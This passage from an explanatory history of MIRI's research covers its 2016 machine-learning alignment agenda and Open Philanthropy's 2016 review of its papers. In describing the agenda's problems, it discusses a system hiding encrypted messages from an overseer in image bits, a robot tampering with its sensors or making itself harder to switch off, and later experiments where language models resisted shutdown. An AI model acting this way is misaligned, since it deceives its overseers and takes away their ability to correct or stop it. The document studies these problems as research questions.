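*Math for AI safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, connects logical induction to cooperation between AI agents. Levine starts from the programs of Bárász, Christiano and others, which cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that their opponent will. Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies of such a program find the proof. A practical version can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. If an opponent would cooperate but the proof is slightly too long, the program treats it exactly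 like an opponent that would defect.

A logical inductor could give the agent something in between, a price on the sentence "my opponent cooperates" that changes as more theorems are proved. Levine offers this as a precise way for an agent with limited computing power to update its confidence. It leaves open how high the price should be before the agent cooperates, and whether two agents that each relied on such a price would cooperate.

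## What was the 2016 machine learning agenda, and what became of it?

The 2014 agenda made no assumption about how people would build AGI. But deep learning was advancing so quickly that, in May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second programme on the narrower case in which methods much like those of the day succeed in creating AGI. Jessica Taylor led the programme. She, Andrew Critch and Patrick LaVictoire made up half of MIRI's research team, and they planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. MIRI also expected this work to make it easier to collaborate with mainstream AI researchers, because they could see its relevance more readily than that of logical uncertainty.

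In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor gave three assumptions behind the agenda. The first was that future AI systems will probably look like more powerful versions of present ones. The second was that AGI will probably arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. The third was that it is a good idea to build AGI that carries out particular tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, before trying to build one that works out what people value and acts on it. Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

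The agenda was a hedge. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* explains that MIRI remained relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced systems without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time.

### Learning from people and being checked by them

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight problems. They wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any in 2016, which ruled out methods that relied on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. They also wanted unusually strong guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

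*Inductive ambiguity identification* is the problem of getting a system to detect when its training examples don't settle a question. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and its builders found that it had learned to measure brightness, because every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and request clarification.

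One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" or KWIK learning, does this by keeping a list of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It answers only when they all roughly agree, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose the person's labels are always right and the learner starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one of them correct. Whenever the hypotheses disagree about a picture, the person's answer eliminates at least one. The learner therefore asks at most 999 questions and never makes a mistake. In the tank case, if the only hypotheses are "tank type" and "brightness", the person's label for a single photograph of an American tank in sunshine eliminates the wrong one.

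The guarantee holds only if the list includes a correct hypothesis, and the real world is too complicated for that. Efficient versions of the method also existed only for hypotheses much simpler than neural networks. Other methods gave weaker guarantees, such as that the right answer would be among the system's suggestions 95% of the time, which is no use if one error could be a disaster.

Taylor tried a weaker assumption. Let Q(*f*) be the probability that the system gives to a labelling rule *f*, and P(*f*) the probability that it ought to give. The system's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if, for some fixed number *k* and every rule *f*,

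Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) / *k*.

With *k* = 20, a rule that deserves a probability of 40% must get at least 2%. Early results suggested that a system could then avoid catastrophic mistakes in some settings, including one where it makes a series of predictions and learns from the answers as it goes.

*Robust human imitation* extends the idea of asking people by making "do what a trusted person would have done, given time to think" the system's whole goal. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that answers questions in ordinary language and learns from a large collection of one person's earlier answers. A second system could try to tell its answers from the person's, and the first would learn to give answers that the second couldn't tell apart. But if the second system can judge only grammar, and not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical sentences. It was also unclear whether imitation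 would work for hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and learning that model could be harder than learning engineering.

A person could instead rate the system's behaviour, and the system could use *reinforcement learning* to adjust that behaviour and get higher ratings. This raises the problem of *informed oversight*. A system that writes novels might be much less intelligent than its reader and still plagiarise undetected, because copying a passage is easier than finding its source.

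Taylor and colleagues give a case where no amount of intelligence helps the overseer. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not sending secret messages to system C. The least significant digits of each picture would normally be random. A can replace them with a message encrypted so that only C can read it. The encrypted message also looks random, so B cannot tell the picture from an innocent one.

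Christiano had suggested that a system should produce a report along with each action, and be rewarded partly for how informative the report is. For example, a system that writes a novel might list the works it borrowed from. But that list would not reveal a hidden message, and nobody knew what kind of report would expose offences the designers had not thought of.

### Pointing the system at the right goal

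Two of the problems concern the system's goals. *Generalizable environmental goals* is the machine learning version of a problem from the 2014 agenda: designers care about the world, but a system receives only data from its sensors. Suppose designers train a robot to put a sandwich in a room, using signals from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. The robot could produce the same signals without a sandwich by holding a photograph of one in front of the camera, putting a rock on the scale and tricking the person.

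Taylor and colleagues proposed to score each state of the world by how closely it resembles a state that certainly contained a sandwich. The comparison would use a few numerical features, chosen to help the system predict what it will observe later. A photograph of a sandwich and a real sandwich may look the same now but will look different once the camera moves, so their features should differ.

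This fails if the robot plugs its sensors into a virtual world, where it will see a sandwich whatever it does next. The designers might fix this by requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the robot enters the virtual world, it can still back out and find the room empty, so the features at that moment should be far from those of a real sandwich. If the distance is 10 and the features can move by at most 1 per step, the distance one step later is still at least 9, and the virtual sandwich gets a low score. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring but had not worked it out formally or tested it.

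*Conservative concepts* deals with odd cases that technically meet a system's goal. Suppose a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then told to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably also admits screwdrivers a millimetre long, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule admits only the original 10,000, and since the system can't copy any of them perfectly, it would make nothing.

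The designers want something between the two, but it was not clear that "between" had an exact meaning. Asking for the object that the system most confidently classifies as a screwdriver makes the problem worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had shown that a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made an image classifier label it a gibbon with 99% confidence, and a system that searches for high confidence will tend to find such cases. Taylor and colleagues suggested that a solution to the first problem might help, because a conservative system could limit itself to making objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers.

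### Limiting the damage from a wrong goal

The remaining three problems assume that the goal may still be slightly wrong. Research on *impact measures* looks for a penalty on large side effects. If people ask a machine to build a house for a homeless family, it shouldn't strip the neighbours' houses for materials. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed to measure impact by predicting some important features of the world both if the machine follows its plan and if it does nothing, then calculating how far apart the predictions are.

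But having a home will change how the family lives, and that counts as impact too. The machine could lower its penalty by finishing the house and locking the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting anything that the finished house causes. This would let the family move in, but the machine would also not be penalized if the house collapsed on them, so it would still need to ask about some effects.

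*Mild optimization* is the problem of building a system that does a job well enough and then stops trying. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it could get to make absolutely sure it had made 1,000. Bostrom had suggested accepting any plan that passes a threshold, such as a 99.9% chance of success. He acknowledged that the first such plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible.

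In 2015 Taylor had proposed a different method, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions that a sensible person might take, each with its probability *p*(*a*). It ranks them by how well they are likely to do the task and keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. Every action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action drops out. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

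expected harm = Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*),

where the first sum runs over the actions it keeps and the second over all actions. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.1, it can rise at most tenfold.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, of which 999 are harmless and one does $1 million of damage. In the worst case, the harmful action also gets the best score on the task.

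| How the system chooses | Actions it chooses from | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted distribution | 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | best 100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | best 10 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Ordinary maximizer | best 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

Quantilizing is attractive mainly because nobody has to say in advance what the harm might be. Taylor and colleagues note that it is the best available compromise if designers know only that trusted actions do little harm on average and assume the worst about everything else.

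The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If a person acting normally has a one in a million chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a one in 100,000 chance. A smaller *q* helps, but it loosens the limit on harm by exactly as much. The limit also weakens over long plans. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes three choices in turn, and the harm depends on all three together, expected harm could rise by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was finding a starting distribution from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is good enough to do the job.

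The last problem, *averting instrumental incentives*, includes the shutdown problem from the 2014 agenda. Suppose a robot has a 99.9% chance of success if it just walks over and makes a sandwich, and most of the remaining risk is that somebody switches it off. It might raise its chance to 99.9999% by making itself harder to switch off. Taylor and colleagues hoped for one method that would remove all such incentives, including the incentive to gather resources and others that nobody had foreseen. They knew of no design that removed even the incentive to stop people from changing the system's goal.

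### Comparison with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, about a month before MIRI's paper. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and had also suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's agenda. Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" have close counterparts in MIRI's agenda. Side effects correspond to impact measures, reward hacking to environmental goals, and changes between training and use to inductive ambiguity, and both agendas cover oversight. The fifth problem, how a system can explore safely while it is still learning, has no close counterpart.

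The papers differ more in how they approach these problems. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could study by experiment in existing systems, while Taylor and colleagues spent more of their paper on subjects with little existing research to build on, such as mild optimization. On oversight, for example, Amodei and colleagues focus on how a system can learn from a small amount of human feedback, because that feedback is expensive. Taylor and colleagues are concerned that the system may be deceiving the person who gives the feedback, in which case more feedback would not necessarily help.

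### What MIRI did with the agenda

By September 2016 the agenda was well staffed on paper, with four people: Taylor, Critch, LaVictoire and Ryan Carey. MIRI (2016) had announced in August that Carey had accepted a position as an assistant research fellow, and Carey joined in September to support Taylor. MIRI still expected the agenda to take up about half of its research time.

The machine learning agenda got much less attention than planned. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the title of the agenda paper), Taylor (2017) admits to having mostly done other things while officially leading it. Taylor worked on logical induction around September 2016, on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in November and December, and then on whether Solomonoff's method of prediction could give rise to subprograms with goals of their own. In April 2017 MIRI reported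 that Taylor, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were working on this last problem, which didn't fit neatly into either agenda.

The published output was small. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists the agenda, a critique of one approach to the shutdown problem, posts by Taylor and Carey on systems that learn from a stream of data, and Taylor's analysis of how errors might spread among people who consult one another. MIRI also ran three workshops on the agenda in 2016, and Carey set up software for a machine learning project with LaVictoire. MIRI blamed the slow progress partly on how preliminary the work was and partly on the time its researchers had spent writing papers. Soares considered spending that time on papers one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year.

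MIRI scored its own progress each year from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based on the largest technical result in each area. It classed most work on the machine learning agenda as either error tolerance, which means limiting the harm from mistakes in a system's design or goals, or value specification. The table gives the scores from MIRI's April 2017 update.

| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
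| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two areas closest to the new agenda were the only ones to fall short in 2016, and MIRI expected little from either in 2017. These forecasts covered only work it meant to publish. They date from March, before MIRI announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, so the agenda was already in trouble when they left. MIRI shifted its research priorities that July, which it attributed partly to their departure and partly to the arrival of four new researchers. Carey had meanwhile taken on a second post at Cambridge. By June 2020, Critch had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. That month, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked in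 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* how technical AI researchers could give more attention to humanity's survival.

Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very hard. The researchers had chosen most of them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, the researchers could see a flaw in an existing method and had a vague sense that something better was possible, for example because people manage it. With logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers had strong reasons to expect a solution before they found one, and could recognise one when they saw it. Nobody could say what a theorem that solved the problem of environmental goals would look like. Taylor had come to think that such problems needed new philosophical ideas before mathematics could help.

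Taylor also preferred theory to experiment, and these problems turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory. A more experimental team might have done better. Taylor had "concrete thoughts" about inductive ambiguity identification and Carey's help with it, but thought in retrospect, though not very confidently, that even this problem was a dead end. MIRI spent too little time on the other seven to support much of a conclusion about them. Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers as a list of problems to think about.

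MIRI reached a similar conclusion in its review of 2017. It still considered the problems highly important, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It did not drop them entirely, and at least one of its workshops that year dealt with the agenda. An outside assessment, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, found that MIRI had shifted towards machine learning less than its announcement suggested, since most of its published work was still on agent foundations. The reviewer had already thought the shift was a mistake.

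By December 2017 MIRI had sorted its research into new categories and put most of the machine learning agenda under *robust delegation*, the problem of handing a task to another agent and being able to trust it. MIRI later gave robust delegation a 4 for 2017, against a forecast of 1, but this is weak evidence that work on the machine learning agenda had recovered. The forecast and the category's scores for 2015 and 2016 were those of Vingean reflection, and the first achievement MIRI listed was progress on how an agent can trust its successors, a problem from the 2014 agenda. Some of the other work was closer to the 2016 problems, including Carey's paper on when a machine that is learning a person's goals might still resist correction.

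### Later work on the eight problems

Other researchers were already working on several of the problems in 2016. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues had described a game in which a person and a machine both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong had studied how to interrupt a learning system without giving it a reason to avoid interruption. Both projects are relevant to instrumental incentives. MIRI won a $75,000 grant for a project with Russell on corrigibility, but the project fell through because MIRI could not fill the research post in time. Russell then received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy to set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI, partly to study corrigibility.

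Researchers were still working on instrumental incentives in 2025 and 2026, mostly on shutdown. Nayebi's 2025 design also relies on an impact measure, its score for avoiding irreversible effects, so the 2016 difficulty of measuring impact remains. The language models that resisted shutdown in the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues behaved much like the robot with the sandwich, so the incentive is no longer hypothetical.

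Human imitation and oversight are now routine parts of AI engineering. Language models first learn to continue human-written text, and developers then usually adjust them using ratings of their answers, many of them from people. The resulting imitators are far more capable than any in 2016, but they lack the guarantees that Taylor and colleagues wanted. Human raters can also still miss anything that is easier for the model to do than for them to detect.

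## What did Open Philanthropy's reviewers find in 2016?

MIRI had done very little work on the machine learning agenda when Open Philanthropy assessed its research in 2016, so the reviewers focused on agent foundations. They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress there. They also doubted, more tentatively, that further progress would do much to make AI safer.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work of evaluating MIRI's research. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would probably contribute. Older work might also have involved Christiano, who was now one of the reviewers.

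All five items belonged to the HRAD part of the 2014 agenda. In one, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote about proof-checking software that can reason about itself. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: the two papers of April 2016, Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Two of the four technical advisors reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reprints the email in which Beckstead divided the questions between the two groups. The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning. The advisors would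 judge how much the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more like them would reduce the risks from AI.

| Item | Internal reviews | External reviews | Reviews made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem-prover paper (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Online-learning paper | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

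Nine of these 17 reviews are public, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Three of the four advisors agreed to have their reviews published anonymously. The table lists seven external reviews, although there were eight external reviewers, and the write-up doesn't explain the difference. Logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, had no external review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Dewey heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews, which remain private.

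Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

### The theorem-prover paper

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, worked with HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in higher-order logic (HOL). They wanted it to accept a form of the principle that whatever it can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system can accept that principle for all its own proofs. They avoided this limit by assuming that there is a large cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

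With that assumption, HOL can describe a *model*, a miniature mathematical world in which all the rules of HOL hold, so anything provable in HOL is true in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to make a statement mean the same thing inside the model and outside it, so if the statement is provable, it is also true outside. Kumar had earlier shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar derived the model of set theory from a simpler assumption.

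Each level of trust requires one more large set. According to the external reviewer, if *n* such sets are enough to prove a statement in the inner copy of HOL, the statement is true outside as long as *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes three could approve an update that assumes two, which could approve an update that assumes one. The paper's example is an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. If infinitely many large sets exist, the method extends to model polymorphism, the approach with the unspecified number *k*.

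The external reviewer was impressed, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer thought one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but that planning it had required some real conceptual leaps. As far as the reviewer knew, no general-purpose proof system had previously supported self-reasoning to any chosen number of levels. But the reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

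The two advisors who reviewed the paper also respected it, and one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But they doubted that the problem would arise in practice. They expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb or on probability, and to draw on evidence about their own reliability much as people do. One advisor thought the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other thought it less promising. The second advisor added that if people did build agents that reason by proof, they could simply give each agent enough extra axioms for any chosen number of rewrites.

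Soares replied that a large finite supply of trust would treat only a symptom. MIRI wanted to know why the best theories of reasoning break down when a reasoner thinks about itself, and he said a rule of thumb that approximates such a theory would probably break down too. MIRI hoped to encourage researchers who verify software to make tools for systems that change themselves, but it did not plan to build AI out of theorem provers. Kumar was leading a follow-up project with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, but progress was slow because HOL needed work.

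Soares agreed, however, that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not face the same obstacle, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI's self-trust theorems for logical inductors, which came out that September, are evidence for this. They count in favour of MIRI's research on logical uncertainty, but they also support the advisors' view that the obstacle in formal logic mattered less than it seemed to.

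### "Inductive Coherence"

This paper set conditions for probabilities to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences, and gave an algorithm that meets them in the long run. The reviewers found the paper clear and apparently correct, but had trouble seeing why it mattered.

One external reviewer, who was also studying how to make decisions with limited computing power, thought the conditions looked arbitrary. For example, the reviewer saw no reason why a decision maker should care about series of sentences in which each implies the next. The reviewer was also unsure how to include prior beliefs, and whether the final probability of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided would mean anything useful.

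The same reviewer had two complaints about speed. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and a number with 309 digits when *n* is 10. Anyone who needed an answer soon would have to stop at a small *n*, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine in general how far such an early answer was from the final one. A similar limit applies to logical induction. The reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and described the researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but asked readers to treat this remark with great caution.

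Soares argued that a doubly exponential algorithm was progress for this purpose despite its slowness, because existing ideals of inductive reasoning, such as Solomonoff's, cannot run on any computer. As for sensibilities, MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the standard methods of computer science, hoping that some were easy and only looked hard because nobody had the right tools.

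The other external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms do not. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. In his example, Solomonoff's predictor and Demski's earlier method give all the axioms of Peano arithmetic together a probability of zero, because they treat the infinitely many induction axioms as independent. If each had a probability of 90%, the first hundred would have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, and adding more axioms would push it towards zero.

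The advisor objected on safety grounds. Overlooking a pattern may be harmless if the system's confidence is low, but a system could meet the paper's conditions while being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself after enough further computation. The advisor preferred research on the faults of actual learning algorithms. For example, *Q-learning*, a popular way to train programs with rewards, tends to overestimate how good the program's situation is, and researchers had recently developed a variant that corrects this.

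Soares thought this kind of research was worthwhile but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. That is a reason for MIRI to work on something else, but it doesn't answer the objection about false certainty, which also applies to logical induction.

### The online-learning paper

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" had the worst reception. Its algorithm, EvOp, learns which forecasters to follow when feedback arrives later and later. One external reviewer found so many problems in the proof of the main theorem that nobody could be sure from the paper that the theorem was true. The reviewer suspected that considerable effort would fix the proof.

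EvOp compares forecasters over a run of predictions whose length depends partly on results that have not yet arrived. One problem was that a forecaster who learns that the run continues past a certain point may also learn something about those results, and the proof assumed otherwise. The paper also claimed without proof that certain quantities form a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each step depends on the past only through the step before.

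A third problem was that the proof put a random quantity into an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers. For example, the chance that a die rolls at least 5 is 1/3, but if the 5 is replaced with whatever number the die rolls, the chance is 1.

Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published an erratum that dealt with the leak of information and the Markov chain, and MIRI added these clarifications to the online version of the paper. Soares's reply did not cover the random quantity, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

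The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two, because the paper ignored efficiency. The reviewer who had found the errors estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. That autumn, Soares said MIRI had finished its proof in less than a week. He agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher review, so MIRI and the reviewers largely agreed on how hard the result was.

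They did disagree about whether a standard method would have worked. Learning theorists often use a weighted average of forecasters, in which a forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially as its losses grow. The first reviewer asked why the paper had not tried this. Soares's reply, which seems to answer the question, was that the method fails on the paper's own example. That example involves growing batches of predictions about coin tosses, and a lucky fourth toss puts the gambler who always says heads far ahead. A weighted average would then put almost all its weight on that gambler for the next 10,000 predictions.

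The advisor's criticism is harder to answer. The theorem assumes that the pool already contains a best possible forecaster, so it is not very surprising that a learner can find this forecaster from short calculations and then predict long ones well. The advisor thought this assumption removed most of the original difficulty. Soares said that such strong assumptions were part of what made prediction possible in such a general setting. He also said that the result was less trivial than the first reviewer had recognised, though still not very large.

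The main defence of both April papers was that they belonged together. According to Soares, neither was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest method for respecting logic and the simplest method for learning frequencies did not fit together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) repeated this argument when it announced the grant, and acknowledged that its own explanations might have been weak. The reviewers could not have known what the papers would lead to. Logical induction shows that the papers were useful steps in MIRI's research, but not that the research would make AI safer.

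### What Soares had predicted

Before the papers went to reviewers, Beckstead asked MIRI how it expected the reviews to turn out. For each paper, Soares gave probabilities that external reviewers would find it "good", "meh" or "bad".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Correct, but unexciting and poorly motivated |
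| Online-learning paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Faulty proofs, little new |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares's forecasts were most accurate for "Inductive Coherence". Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would accept the mathematics and then wonder what it was for. The first external reviewer and the advisor both complained that the online-learning paper ignored obvious simplifications, as Soares had expected. The advisors were also to judge the theorem-prover paper's importance for AI risk. Soares gave a 15% chance that they would think it good, and neither was enthusiastic.

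Soares was most clearly wrong about the theorem-prover paper, which he expected most external reviewers not to understand and thought less likely to impress them than "Inductive Coherence" or "Optimal Predictors". He also failed to predict the problems with the proofs. He had written that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, or by a reviewer calling the online-learning result incorrect. No reviewer said that the theorem was false, but one said that the proof failed to establish it. Soares had warned that the probabilities were rough, and they are hard to score more exactly with only one or two external reviews per paper.

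MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against MIRI. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when progress was good and 90% of the time when it was poor, someone who began with a 50% probability of good progress should lower it only to 47%. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction, so the accuracy of the forecasts does not show whether MIRI had made good progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

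In an email written before the reviews, which Soares reprinted, Yudkowsky offered a related defence. He argued that useful ideas about AI safety would usually have simple cores, and that they would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He thought a difficult proof was more likely to mean that researchers were still confused. On this view, it hardly matters how long a graduate student would need to reproduce a result. This is a fair point about new fields, but it leaves outsiders with no easy way to tell a simple, deep idea from a trivial one.

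### The dispute over the papers

In October 2016, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI in the effective altruism movement, asked Soares why MIRI had submitted papers that it expected to make a poor impression when people already doubted the quality of its technical work.

Soares blamed an honest misunderstanding. MIRI had sent the results it considered most important and counted the two April papers as a single result because what made them interesting was how they conflicted. Open Philanthropy then had people review them separately. When Soares gave the online-learning paper only an 8% chance of a good external review, Open Philanthropy took this to mean that the external reviews would reveal little but the advisors' reviews would still be informative. Soares had meant that the papers themselves revealed little about MIRI's output, and each side was surprised by the other's interpretation.

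MIRI had also proposed "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", a paper about agents that learn to predict one another in games. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of impressing external reviewers, far more than he gave any paper in the table. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria. The paper later appeared at a leading AI conference.

Including it would probably have improved the verdict on MIRI's technical ability. It would have helped less with the verdict on relevance, because the advisors doubted the direction of the research even when they admired a paper. MIRI also had few papers to choose from. By Soares's count, it had released only ten directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

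### The overall judgement

Open Philanthropy judged the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors stressed the word "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

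This comparison doesn't measure the whole institute, because it covers only five items from a larger body of work, chosen to favour newer staff. It also fits poorly with the opinion of the theorem-prover paper's external reviewer, who thought that few people could have begun the project. Still, MIRI had picked the items as some of its best recent work, and it was spending about $1.7 million a year.

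The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. There was strong agreement that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to *transformative AI* within 20 years. Open Philanthropy uses this term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

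Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and said it might not fully understand the research. Some advisors thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if researchers pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy said this might be because he understood the problem better.

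Soares thought most of the disagreement was about two questions. The first was how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Soares thought it would be much harder than the advisors did. The second was how much basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first, and Soares was more hopeful about this than the advisors were. The papers could not settle either question. Dewey published a fuller argument against the agenda in July 2017.

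### Reactions from outside

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, shared Open Philanthropy's doubts but found its comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of them, whereas Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard. Stating a problem precisely is itself an achievement, and the solution may not be hard after that. It is also easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one.

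Steinhardt, one of the advisors, answered that the reviewers had paid attention to this. Several of them had asked whether MIRI's definitions captured the problem it cared about, and had concluded that the definitions did not. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the review had looked at theory-building more closely than the post implied, but remained more willing to believe that MIRI had useful ideas that it was explaining badly. This was partly because MIRI's researchers had repeatedly failed to convince Cotton-Barratt that decision theory mattered for AI safety, and then succeeded more than a year later.

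Cotton-Barratt first donated to MIRI that year, partly because other kinds of safety research were growing fast and seemed to need people more than money. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had moved to Open Philanthropy but took no part in the grant decision. He also donated and had much the same reaction to the write-up.

Lewis thought the review was more damaging than MIRI admitted. Lewis found the student comparison harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers, and was less troubled by the doubts about relevance, since it made sense for the field to try several approaches. The reviewers' low opinion of the results worried Lewis more. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, so Lewis found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Lewis argued that if MIRI's ideas were still too difficult to convey, it looked "more like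 a mystical tradition than a research group".

Soares accepted some of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures an AI system would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer directly, instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose most of its problems on the basis of such failures. Partway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of MIRI's views, which Soares found misrepresented many of them. This makes it more plausible that MIRI had a better case than the one the reviewers heard. But the two had already talked at length by then, and a case that is so hard to explain to a sympathetic specialist would be hard for anyone to check.

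Lewis bet Carl Shulman, another member of the movement, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. Lewis lost the bet after the 2017 grant, and the money went to MIRI.

### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

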